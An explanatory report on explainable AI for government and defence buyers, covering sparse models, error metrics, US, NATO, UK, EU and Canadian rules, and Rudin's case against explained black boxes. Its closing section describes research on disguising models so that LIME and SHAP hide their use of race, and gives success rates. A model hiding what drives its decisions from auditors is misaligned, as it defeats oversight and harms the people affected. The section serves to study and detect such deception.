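# Explainable AI in government and defence: models with few decision points, their accuracy, and how buyers enforce auditability

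## What does it mean to audit a model's decision path?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of AI research that tries to make a model's output understandable to the people who use it or answer for it. A model here is a formula that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones, for example to judge whether an applicant will default or a truck has a fault. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to about 2016, when DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, announced a programme under that name. Models simple enough to read directly are much older, and the paper traces them to the expert systems of the 1950s and a first decision-tree algorithm in 1963.

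Auditing a model's decision path means following one case through the model's tests to the output, and checking the tests and the result against a standard set beforehand. Each test is a decision point, where the path branches on one input, such as "age over 30?". Audits matter particularly to public bodies, which must answer for individual decisions, sometimes years later, to people who never chose the software. US courts, for instance, consult a proprietary model called COMPAS on parole and bail. One response is to use a sparse model, which gives weight to few inputs or has few decision points.

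### A tree with four leaves

Suppose an army depot has more vehicles than its inspectors can examine. For each vehicle, the depot records the kilometres since the last service, whether an oil-pressure warning came on in the past 30 days, and the vehicle's age. A decision tree with three decision points sorts the vehicles into four leaves. Each leaf is the end of a path and gives a prediction. The last two columns of the table count a hundred vehicles that were not used to build the tree and that mechanics later took apart and checked.

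| Leaf | Path | Output | Vehicles | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Over 10,000 km since service; oil warning | Inspect | 10 | 6 |
| B | Over 10,000 km since service; no oil warning | Release | 30 | 1 |
| C | 10,000 km or less; older than 12 years | Inspect | 10 | 2 |
| D | 10,000 km or less; 12 years or younger | Release | 50 | 1 |

Truck 17 has run 14,200 km since its last service, shows no oil warning and is six years old. Because the distance exceeds 10,000 km, the model next checks for an oil warning. There is none, so the path ends at leaf B (release) without using the truck's age.

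Truck 42 is 15 years old, has run 3,000 km since its service and has an oil warning. Because the distance is short, the next test is the truck's age, which leads to leaf C (inspect). The oil warning plays no part in this decision, though a mechanic might guess that it did. A five-year-old truck with the same distance and warning would reach leaf D and be allowed to leave.

That is a defect in the tree, and anyone can find it by reading two lines of the table. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, write that tracing the path is enough to explain a tree's prediction. An auditor also checks that the recorded facts about truck 42 were right, compares the result of tracing the path by hand with what the depot's system put out on the day, and asks whether the depot can defend each test.

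### Sixteen paths or a million weights

Each yes/no question splits a path in two, so a tree with *d* questions per path has at most 2^*d* leaves and 2^*d* − 1 decision points. With four questions per path, that is at most 16 leaves and 15 decision points. An auditor can print all 16 paths on a page and make up a test vehicle for each, plus a few at and around each threshold (such as a truck at exactly 10,000 km). Every vehicle at a leaf gets the same output, so those tests cover everything the tree can do.

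A deep neural network has no such list. It multiplies the inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple curve, and feeds the results into another layer of the same kind. With the depot's three inputs, two layers of 1,000 units each and one output, the network has 3,000 + 1,000,000 + 1,000 weights, or just over a million, and most of them affect the result for every truck. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) points out that a printout of all the weights is a complete account of the computation, but that nobody can understand it except for the most trivial problems. An auditor can test the network on as many vehicles as she likes, but she is only sampling its behaviour and cannot check every case.

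A decision tree can be too large to audit as a whole even when each path is short. A tree with twenty questions per path can have 1,048,576 leaves. A clerk could read any single path, which is twenty lines long, but nobody could read the whole tree. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time, and he notes that a tree's total size may grow much faster than the length of its paths. He concludes that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A buyer who specifies a decision tree without capping its size therefore has little assurance that anyone will be able to understand the whole model. Rudin and colleagues defend small models partly by citing the psychological finding that people can handle about five to nine things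 at once, though they also warn that more sparsity does not always make a model easier to understand.

How easily a person can understand a tree also depends on its inputs. Suppose a fault occurs whenever the left brake pad is thinner than the right. A tree that can only compare one reading with a fixed number needs many tests to approximate this simple rule, and Sheh and Monteath judge such a tree to be no more informative to a human than the weights of a network. The depot can easily fix this by recording the difference between the pads as an input, so that the tree needs only one decision point, but somebody has to think of doing so.

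### Other forms that a person can read

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits a case decides it. The inspection tree becomes a list of two rules and a default: if over 10,000 km and oil warning, inspect; else if 10,000 km or less and older than 12 years, inspect; else release. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a real example that predicts re-arrest within two years from three such rules about age, sex and prior offences.

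A scoring sheet adds up a few whole-number points, and the total gives a risk or a yes-or-no answer. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one for sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder. It gives 4 points for age 60 or over, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and another 2 for at least 40, and it subtracts 6 for being female. Patients who score above 1 go to a clinic for testing. A 62-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 25 can work out by hand that she scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 and will be sent for testing, and that without high blood pressure she would score −2 and would not be.

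An additive model has one curve per input and adds up the curves' heights at the input values. For a truck, the sum might be a baseline of −3.0, plus 1.2 for distance, 0 for the oil warning and 0.8 for age, for a total of −1.0. A standard formula called the logistic function converts that total into a risk of about 27%. The auditor can read the curves off a chart. Some additive models also include a few terms for pairs of inputs, which she can read off a heat map. The best-known modern kind is the explainable boosting machine, which builds its curves from many very small trees.

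Strictly speaking, an additive model has no decision path, because every input contributes to every case. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) accordingly classes trees as simulatable and additive models as decomposable, Lipton's word for a model whose separate parts each make sense by themselves. It is easy to read too much into those parts. Lipton points out that the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes inputs such as old age. The points on a sheet show how the model computes its answer, but not what causes flu or truck breakdowns.

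### Four properties that buyers run together

One problem with requirements for "explainable" systems is that the terms are used inconsistently. Mumuni and Mumuni acknowledge that they use interpretability and explainability interchangeably. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the AI risk framework that the US standards agency is now revising, uses explainability for a system's mechanisms and interpretability for the meaning of its output. A 2021 US Department of Defense memorandum on responsible AI includes a principle called "Traceable" that also covers staff understanding and "transparent and auditable methodologies". These terms cover four different properties, and the depot can have any of them while lacking another.

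A model is **interpretable**, in the sense shared by Rudin and by Billa and colleagues, if a person can read and follow its own computation. The inspection tree is interpretable. The opposite is a black box, and Rudin counts two kinds: a model too complicated for anyone to comprehend, and a model that its owner keeps secret. A contractor who will not disclose the four-leaf tree is therefore selling the depot a black box, however simple the tree is.

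A **post-hoc explanation** is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Say the depot uses the million-weight network, and a second model prints a reason such as "high mileage" beside each truck. If the second model agrees with the network 90% of the time, ten printouts in a hundred are wrong, and the reader can't tell which ten. Even if the two models always agreed, the printed reasons could be wrong. The network might rely on where a truck is stationed, and if the desert base has the oldest trucks, the printed reason could be "old" every time even though the network never used age. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed. Rudin treats the risk of unfaithful explanations as a reason to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions.

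**Traceability** depends on records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time, and *Outlining Traceability* (2021) adds how people created the system and for what purpose. The network can have all these records, including a log of the date, model version, inputs and output for truck 17, and a file on the training data. The depot could replay the decision exactly and still not know why the network produced that output. The tree, meanwhile, could be printed on an undated card that anyone can follow, with no record of whether it was the version in force in March or who chose 10,000 km. Even good records do not show whether 10,000 km was a sensible choice. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes one technical definition under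 which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing", but finds no instrument in the record it examined that judges whether this promise is met.

**Auditability** means that an outsider can check a system and its decisions against stated criteria. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, argue that a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable, provided that it has documentation and data records and that the auditor can access its logs. Suppose the depot's contract says that the system may miss at most one defective vehicle in ten. An outside auditor can run the network on the hundred stripped vehicles and count the defective ones it misses, without reading its weights. If the depot used an open tree but had no such criterion, or no record of which trucks turned out defective, she could check little beyond whether the depot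 followed its own card.

Verma and colleagues still treat transparency and explainability as important aids to an audit, and the example supports this view. The tree misses two defective vehicles in ten, so it fails that contract, as would a network that missed the same number. But with the tree, the auditor can also see that one missed vehicle ended at leaf B and the other at leaf D, and she can examine the tests that sent them there.

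### Counting the errors

That count of two in ten is one of several ways to score a model, and they can give very different results. Here, a positive is a defective vehicle. The tree sends 20 vehicles to inspection, of which 8 are defective and 12 are sound. The 12 sound vehicles are false positives, and each wastes an inspection. The tree releases the other 80 vehicles to the road, including 2 defective ones, which are false negatives.

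*Accuracy* is the share of all cases that the model gets right, here 8 + 78 out of 100, or 86%. Releasing every vehicle without inspection would score 90%, because only ten are defective. When positives are rare, accuracy mostly reflects how rare they are. NIST advises looking at the rates of false positives (here 12 of 90 sound vehicles, about 13%) and false negatives (2 of 10 defective ones, 20%).

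*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of inspected vehicles that prove defective (8 of 20), and recall is the share of defective vehicles that the tree catches (8 of 10). F1 equals twice the number of catches divided by the sum of twice the catches and all the errors. With 8 catches, 12 false alarms and 2 missed defects, it is 16 / (16 + 12 + 2), or 0.53. A perfect model scores 1, and a policy of releasing every vehicle scores 0.

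Neither accuracy nor F1 reflects how much harm each kind of error does. If the depot inspected only leaf A, accuracy would rise to 92% and F1 to 0.60, but the number of defective trucks on the road would double from two to four. If a wasted inspection counts as one unit of harm and a missed defect as ten, the original tree causes 12 + 20 = 32 units, while inspecting only leaf A causes 4 + 40 = 44.

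*AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks cases, without using a cut-off. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defective vehicle a higher risk than a randomly chosen sound one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing has an expected AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. Suppose the data used to build the tree rank the leaves A, C, B, D from riskiest to safest. The hundred vehicles, 10 defective and 90 sound, make 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. The tree ranks 780 of them correctly, counting ties as half, so the AUC is 0.87, whichever leaves the depot decides to inspect. Rudin and colleagues use error rates for a scoring sheet with a fixed cut-off, and AUC and calibration for a sheet that reports a risk. Calibration is whether the stated risks match the actual rates, so that about 15% of vehicles with a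 stated risk of 15% turn out defective.

Easy cases in the test can also inflate AUC. If a tester adds a hundred factory-new trucks, all sound and all at leaf D, the tree still misses the same two defects, but its AUC rises from 0.87 to 0.91 and its accuracy from 86% to 93%. F1 stays at 0.53 because it ignores sound vehicles that the tree rightly releases. Rudin and colleagues cite an example from fertility medicine, where "obvious" cases in the sample had inflated the reported AUC of a black-box model. A buyer comparing two bids by their AUC needs to know which vehicles each bidder tested.

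## Do defence and government rules require interpretable models?

Almost no defence or government rules require interpretable models. The main rules in the United States, NATO, Britain, the European Union and Canada do not tell buyers which type of model to choose. Depending on the rule, staff must understand the system well enough to do their jobs, somebody must keep records and run tests, or an official must give a reason to the person affected. A contractor can meet most of these demands with a deep neural network. The opposite belief is easy to find in the press. For example, Breaking Defense, a trade news site, summed up the Pentagon's AI principles as meaning that its programmes are "not black boxes" that turn out biased or false results.

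### The Pentagon's principles and its weapons directive

The US defense secretary adopted the department's AI principles on 21 February 2020. They cover all of the department's AI, for combat and other uses, and require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Only "traceable" has much to do with explanation. It requires auditable methods, data sources and documentation, and it requires relevant staff to have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, how developers built it and how to operate it.

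Most of that concerns how people build and document a system, with very little about how the model computes an answer. The army depot could comply with its million-weight network if the contractor gave the army access to the training data and design files, and the inspectors learned what the network is for and how often it misses a defect. The word "appropriate" also lets the department decide how much understanding is enough.

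The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, has stronger wording. It binds the whole department when it designs, buys, tests or uses autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and it repeats the 2020 principles in full. It requires designers to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023), who annotated the directive for the think tank CNAS, notes that this line was new and links it to the rise of deep learning since the first version in 2012, because deep networks often have problems with transparency and explainability.

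I would be surprised if the drafters meant the line to ban such networks in weapons, though one could read it that way. They could have stated a ban on deep networks explicitly. The line requires that staff be able to explain the technology, and an engineer who can describe what a targeting network learned from, what it responds to and where it fails has arguably done so. The requirement is also listed alongside others, including cybersecurity and controls. The word "appropriate" qualifies the whole list, and what the list requires depends on how bad an unintended engagement would be.

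The directive puts much more weight on testing and senior approval. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three officials of the same ranks must approve them again before they reach the field. A weapon needs a new review if later changes to its algorithms take it outside what the officials approved. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that shoot at incoming missiles to defend a base or ship from sudden attack. According to Breaking Defense, the deputy secretary can waive either or both reviews "in cases of urgent military need".

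The directive requires an interface that operators can readily understand, and gives the example of a display that clearly shows which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. Operators also need feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A system could meet these requirements without showing the crew why its model identified a shape as a tank.

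The directive requires the under secretary for research and the chief digital and AI officer to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the principles. This suggests that, as of January 2023, principles such as "traceable" were not yet specific enough for an inspector to pass or fail a product against them.

The directive also applies only to weapon systems, and it excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed vehicles and aircraft. It therefore doesn't cover the depot's inspection model or software that screens recruits.

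### What changed in 2026

Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, issued a new AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* describes its purpose as speeding up AI adoption across the Pentagon. The memorandum set a goal of fielding the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release and made "model objectivity" a main criterion for buying them. Its passage on responsible AI is about keeping ideological tuning and suppliers' usage restrictions out of military models, and does not address whether a person can follow a model's computation.

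The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) goes further. It binds the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that run national security systems, meaning federal systems for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar uses. Their AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a set of objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The depot could meet this definition of controllability by watching its network's error rate and switching the network off when the rate rose, without knowing why it had sent truck 17 out.

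The memorandum's public text does not contain the words "explainable", "interpretable", "transparent" or "traceable" (there is also a classified annex). It requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and training for staff. It also directs agencies to make "the most advanced frontier models" widely available to national security staff "without delay". Those models are among the largest and hardest to interpret, so a contractor who offers the Pentagon a decision tree with four leaves cannot claim that presidential policy favours it.

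NSPM-11 also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's policy on the same subject, and its associated guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the older document outdated and criticises its "ideological mandates". The 2020 principles seem to remain in place, since they predate the Biden memorandum by more than four years and NSPM-11 does not mention them. Their force is less certain, because Directive 3000.09 is one of the documents that make them binding, and the president ordered an update of that directive.

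The Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and must now review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for modest changes to the directive's definitions. Bidders who rely on the phrase "explainable by relevant personnel" should first check that the current directive still contains it.

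Other recent texts also regulate who acts and what they record, and leave the type of model open. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write into law Directive 3000.09's existing requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The military's targeting doctrine moved towards more autonomy in April. It envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

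A Pentagon software instruction that took effect on 8 September is an example of a pure traceability rule. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. The record goes into the software's evidence file so that somebody can later trace the parts that AI produced. People must also review the resulting code, though not the model that wrote it, and approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical functions.

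### US civilian agencies

Outside national security, the governing text is the Executive Office of the President's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 3 April 2025). It contains the closest thing to a preference for interpretable models in the US rules. When agencies revise their internal policies on computing, data and security, they should try to promote models that need less data and computing power and are "inherently more explainable, where possible". "Inherently" seems to favour a model that people can read over a black box with an explanation attached. But the sentence is a recommendation, qualified by "where possible", and it applies to agencies' own policies rather than to any particular purchase.

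The binding part of M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights, safety, or access to things such as housing, credit and public services. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document seven practices for each such use:

1. Test the system before deployment, under conditions that reflect the expected real-world outcomes.
2. Write an impact assessment that covers the purpose, the data, the likely effects and the costs. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.
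3. Monitor the system after deployment, with "traceability and transparency" in the evaluation where possible.
4. Train operators to interpret the output and act on it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people whom a decision harms a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

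An agency that does not comply must stop using the AI, but its chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Small pilots are exempt. Intelligence agencies are exempt from all seven practices, and none of M-25-21 applies to AI that is part of a national security system.

That last exclusion does not cover every military system, because the statutory definition of a national security system leaves out routine business applications, including logistics. An army depot's truck-inspection model could therefore fall under the civilian memorandum and would probably count as high-impact, because a truck with bad brakes can kill people.

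If it does, the seven practices still would not stop the depot from buying the million-weight network, even if the contractor kept the weights secret. An agency without access to the code, model or data "must use alternative test methodologies", such as querying the service and observing the outputs, or giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. So the memorandum explicitly provides for both complicated and secret black boxes. The second method is weak because a vendor who has seen the test vehicles can train the next version on them. M-25-21 separately encourages agencies to check for this problem.

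Being easy to read, however, does not exempt the four-leaf tree. M-25-21 states that no system is too simple to count as AI, but it excludes systems whose behaviour comes only from rules that humans define. Suppose a computer fitted the tree to past repair records, and a sergeant wrote down the same three questions from experience. Both trees would send the same trucks to inspection, but the depot would have to carry out all seven practices for the computer's tree and none for the sergeant's.

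The Trump administration's M-25-21 replaced the Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10. The earlier memorandum, issued under Biden, did not require readable models either. It has almost the same sentence about testing a model from the outside, and an identical exclusion for national security systems.

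The change mostly removed information and choices for the people affected. Under M-24-10, an agency had to notify a person when the use of AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits. The notice had to include a way to contact the agency and, where relevant, information on the right to appeal. Agencies also had to publish plain-language documentation and let people opt for a human instead of the AI, where practicable. The seven practices of 2025 include none of these requirements. The right to an appeal remains, but it is less useful to someone who does not know that a model was involved.

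Even M-24-10 did not create a right to an explanation. It required agencies to abide by "any existing obligations to provide explanations", which came from other laws that remained in force after the memorandum ended. Agencies must also consult separate memoranda on buying AI, M-25-22 and M-26-04.

### NATO, Britain, the EU and Canada

NATO adopted six principles for the use of AI in October 2021, as a political commitment by its member states. One of them, "explainability and traceability", requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods, sources and procedures. This wording is close to the US wording of 2020 and equally open to interpretation.

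The British rule deals more openly with black boxes. JSP 936, a directive the UK Ministry of Defence published in November 2024 for its own organisation, puts into practice five ethical principles from a 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The "understanding" principle requires that relevant individuals appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers include ways to make this possible. The 2022 paper acknowledges that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully, and concludes that the ministry must be able to audit "either the systems or their outputs" to a level that satisfies the people who are accountable. The depot's network could pass an audit of its outputs on its error count alone.

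The EU's AI Act is a law that binds both private companies and public bodies, and breaking it can lead to fines. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make its operation transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known risks. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically. Many government uses of AI that affect individuals count as high-risk, including deciding who gets welfare benefits and assessing asylum claims.

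Under Article 86, someone significantly and adversely affected by a decision can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Because these are elements of the decision rather than of the model, a welfare officer who refuses a claim after looking at a risk score can explain that the score flagged the claim and that she then found undeclared income. This may be a good explanation for the claimant, even though it doesn't explain how the model arrived at the score.

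Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act does not require an army's targeting model to be explainable. The high-risk obligations, including Article 13, do not yet apply to other systems either. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, reports that an amendment this summer postponed them to December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives two dates, 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, 2 August 2028.

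Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making does more for individuals than the other rules do. It binds federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions or help officials make them, though the 2019 text excluded national security systems. Departments must give a meaningful explanation of how and why a decision was made. A general account of common outcomes can be enough for low-impact systems, but a person refused a benefit through a high-impact system must receive the explanation with the refusal, including the main factors behind the decision. Etemad, whose company sells compliance services, reports that older systems had to meet the latest version of the directive by 24 June 2026.

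A department using a scoring sheet could copy those principal factors from the sheet, but one using a black box would have to get them from a post-hoc method, and they might not match what the model computed. The directive also favours readable models through the questionnaire that departments must fill in to find a system's impact level. One question is whether the algorithm will be difficult to interpret or explain, and a "yes" adds to the score. A higher score can bring heavier duties, such as outside peer review, so a readable model may save a department some work, though it is still free to choose a black box.

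### The rules that come closest

France has gone furthest towards excluding a type of model. In June 2018 its Constitutional Council upheld a law that lets public authorities make individual decisions by algorithm alone, subject to conditions. The authority must be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. It may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

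The ban on self-revising algorithms rules out a model that keeps learning after deployment, but not a network whose weights are frozen. The duty to explain is harder to meet with a network, since "how the algorithm dealt with their case" sounds very much like a decision path, and a second model's approximation of the reasons is a poor substitute. I think a cautious French authority would choose a sparse model for such decisions. But the conditions apply only where no official takes part in the decision, so an authority can also avoid them by having a human sign off.

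A 2019 Idaho law requires the builders of risk scores used by its courts before trial to open the documents and data behind them to public inspection. It also lets defendants review all the calculations behind their own scores. The law excludes secret models such as COMPAS, unless the owner agrees to disclose them, but it allows complicated ones. The builder of a neural network could comply by giving the defendant a list of a million multiplications.

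DARPA's 2016 call for research proposals named interpretable models, but only as one of three approaches to explanation that researchers could take. No army was going to field the results of that research directly.

The table sets out what the rules require, leaving aside testing, which nearly all of them include.

| Rule | Understanding by staff | Records about the system | Reason to the person affected |
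|---|---|---|---|
| US defence principles (2020) | "Appropriate" | Auditable data sources and documentation | No |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Technology "explainable by relevant personnel" | As in the 2020 principles | No |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | Training in use | None named in the public text | No |
| M-25-21 (2025) | Operators trained to interpret output | Impact assessment; traceability "where possible" | Appeal, but no stated reason |
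| NATO principles (2021) | "Appropriately understandable" | Review methods and procedures | No |
| UK JSP 936 (2024) | Appropriate to the role | Enough to audit the system or its outputs | No |
| EU AI Act | Users can interpret output | Automatic logs | Yes, outside defence |
| Canada's directive | Staff training | Impact assessment | Yes |

The pattern in the last column arises because governments owe a reason to citizens who can appeal, and the target of a weapon cannot. Defence rules therefore require only that the military's own staff understand the system, which is the demand a contractor can most easily meet with training and documentation. The claim that buyers require sparse models is most often made about defence, where it is weakest. It is somewhat more true of welfare, tax and immigration offices in countries such as France and Canada, where an official who cannot give the reason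 for a refusal is in legal trouble.

None of these rules prevents a buyer from asking for a readable model. A depot commander who wants the four-leaf tree can put it in the specification, and an American commander whose system falls under M-25-21 can cite its sentence about "inherently more explainable" models. But the commander will have to justify the choice on its merits, because no regulation requires it.

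## Why prefer a small readable model to an explained black box?

The best-known answer comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. She objects to the common practice of using a black box and attaching a post-hoc explanation to it. In the blog post *Your "Explainable AI" Requirement Isn't Doing What You Think*, raechipera, a consultant who sells readable systems, writes that suppliers often meet a government's demand for "explainable AI" this way. Suppliers submit charts from LIME or SHAP, two popular explanation methods, and evaluators mark the requirement as met, raechipera says.

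### Rudin's argument and her rule

"Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes. If the explanation were a simple, readable model that matched everything the depot's network computed, the depot could replace the network with it. So if the depot still needs the network, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. The inspectors do not know where, so Rudin concludes that they can trust neither the printed reasons nor the network.

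The depot could reduce this problem by printing both models' outputs. If the network's output is "release" and the second model's is "inspect", the inspector knows to ignore the reason. But this check misses explanations that match the network's output while using different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, which reporters at the news organisation ProPublica approximated with a linear formula that included race. They concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after they accounted for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not seem to be linear. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that uses race can imitate a model that doesn't. She prefers to call such approximations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

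Other explanations are accurate but leave out too much. A saliency map shades the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. Rudin prints two such maps for the same photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look nearly identical. An intelligence analyst with such a map would learn which pixels mattered, but not why the network labelled a vehicle a tank instead of a tractor.

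Rudin proposes a possible law that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Sellers would have to make sure that no such model exists, and she suggests that selling a black box when one does could count as false advertising. Her weaker alternative would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) is stricter, allowing black boxes in high-stakes decisions only when "absolutely necessary", and expresses doubt that they ever are.

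The main rule holds even if a black box's explanations are correct, because the depot loses no accuracy by choosing an equally accurate model that a person can read. The rule is hard to enforce, though, because nobody can prove that no such model exists, and a seller who barely looks for one will not find it. The weaker rule is easier to enforce because it requires a number. Both rules allow a black box that is more accurate than the readable model, but the buyer then needs to know how good its explanations are.

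### Can an imperfect explanation still be useful?

Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies to a simple model that stands in for the whole black box, but not to every statement about a single decision. For example, one path through a huge decision tree is a complete and true account of one decision, though it could not replace the tree. LIME and SHAP mostly describe single decisions, so logic alone cannot show that they are wrong.

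Scientists also often use false descriptions. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the example of the ideal gas law, which falsely assumes that gas particles do not interact. This is harmless at low pressure and high temperature, where interactions hardly affect the result. She contrasts it with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. That simplification attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed it. Sullivan judges a simplification by whether it distorts something that affects the answer. She finds that the leading explanation methods often fail this test, and cites an experiment in which the best method only approached 85% agreement with the black box.

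*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) defends these methods on practical grounds. It argues that we rely on human experts even though their explanations often fail to match how they reached their judgments. It cites a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also saw saliency maps. Another defence, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), accepts that research on computational complexity formally supports Rudin's point about fidelity.

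Rudin herself describes a case where an explanation would have helped. Researchers found that a network for reading X-rays was using the word "portable", which was printed on some images and identified the type of machine. She writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed the problem. An engineer who sees the word highlighted can cover it, run the network again and see whether the output changes, so an explanation that is wrong one time in ten can still save her time. A claimant who receives a printed reason for losing a benefit usually can't run any such test. Occasional errors therefore justify rejecting these explanations as the official reason for a decision, but not as a tool for engineers looking for faults.

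### How LIME and SHAP assign credit

LIME makes many altered copies of a case, runs the black box on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs. SHAP compares the case with a baseline and divides the difference in output among the inputs. In principle, it switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to the case's values, in every order, and averages the change each input causes.

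The depot's four-leaf tree shows how this credit can differ from the decision path. "Inspect" counts as 1 and "release" as 0. The case is truck 42 (3,000 km, oil warning, 15 years old), which the tree sends to inspection. The baseline is truck 17 (14,200 km, no warning, six years old), which the tree releases.

| Order of switching | Distance | Warning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, warning, age | 0 | 0 | 1 |
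| Distance, age, warning | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Warning, distance, age | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warning, age, distance | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Age, distance, warning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Age, warning, distance | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | ½ | ½ |

SHAP gives half the credit to the oil warning, which played no part in the decision, and none to distance, which the tree tested first. The warning gets credit because SHAP also runs the tree on imaginary trucks, such as one with truck 17's distance and truck 42's warning. If the baseline is instead a five-year-old truck with 3,000 km and no warning, age gets all the credit. Both calculations are correct, but they measure how the output changes when values are swapped, not how the tree reached its decision. In practice, SHAP software usually averages over many baseline cases, but the result still depends on which cases it uses.

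### Explanations that hide what a model uses

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, tested whether an auditor could catch a falsified explanation. They used records of German loan applicants, US defendants and crime in US communities, with models that decided on sex or race alone. They modified each model so that LIME or SHAP would name an irrelevant input as the most important. They checked whether three measures of explanation quality scored the true explanation above the false one, in ten combinations of dataset and attack. Two existing measures, which work by changing an input and recording how far the output moves, failed in three and seven of the ten combinations respectively.

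The team's own measure, AXE, never failed in the experiment. It scores an explanation by how well the input it names predicts the model's output on real cases. True explanations scored at least 0.955 and false ones at most 0.765. However, each model used only one input, which made the true explanation easy to recognise. AXE could also give a false explanation a high score. Because the desert base's trucks are old, for example, age would score well even if the network used only the station.

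Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) presented the attack in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They used the COMPAS records of 6,172 people in Florida to build disguised versions of a model that classified defendants by race alone. On cases held back for testing, LIME's explanations showed a meaningless decoy input in place of race 100% of the time, and SHAP's did so 84% of the time. But the version built to fool SHAP matched the original model's decisions in only 91% of test cases, and models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an auditor who ran both methods would have had a better chance of noticing the disguise.

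Publishing all of a model's predictions would not prevent this kind of deception. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that it remains possible as long as the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model directly.

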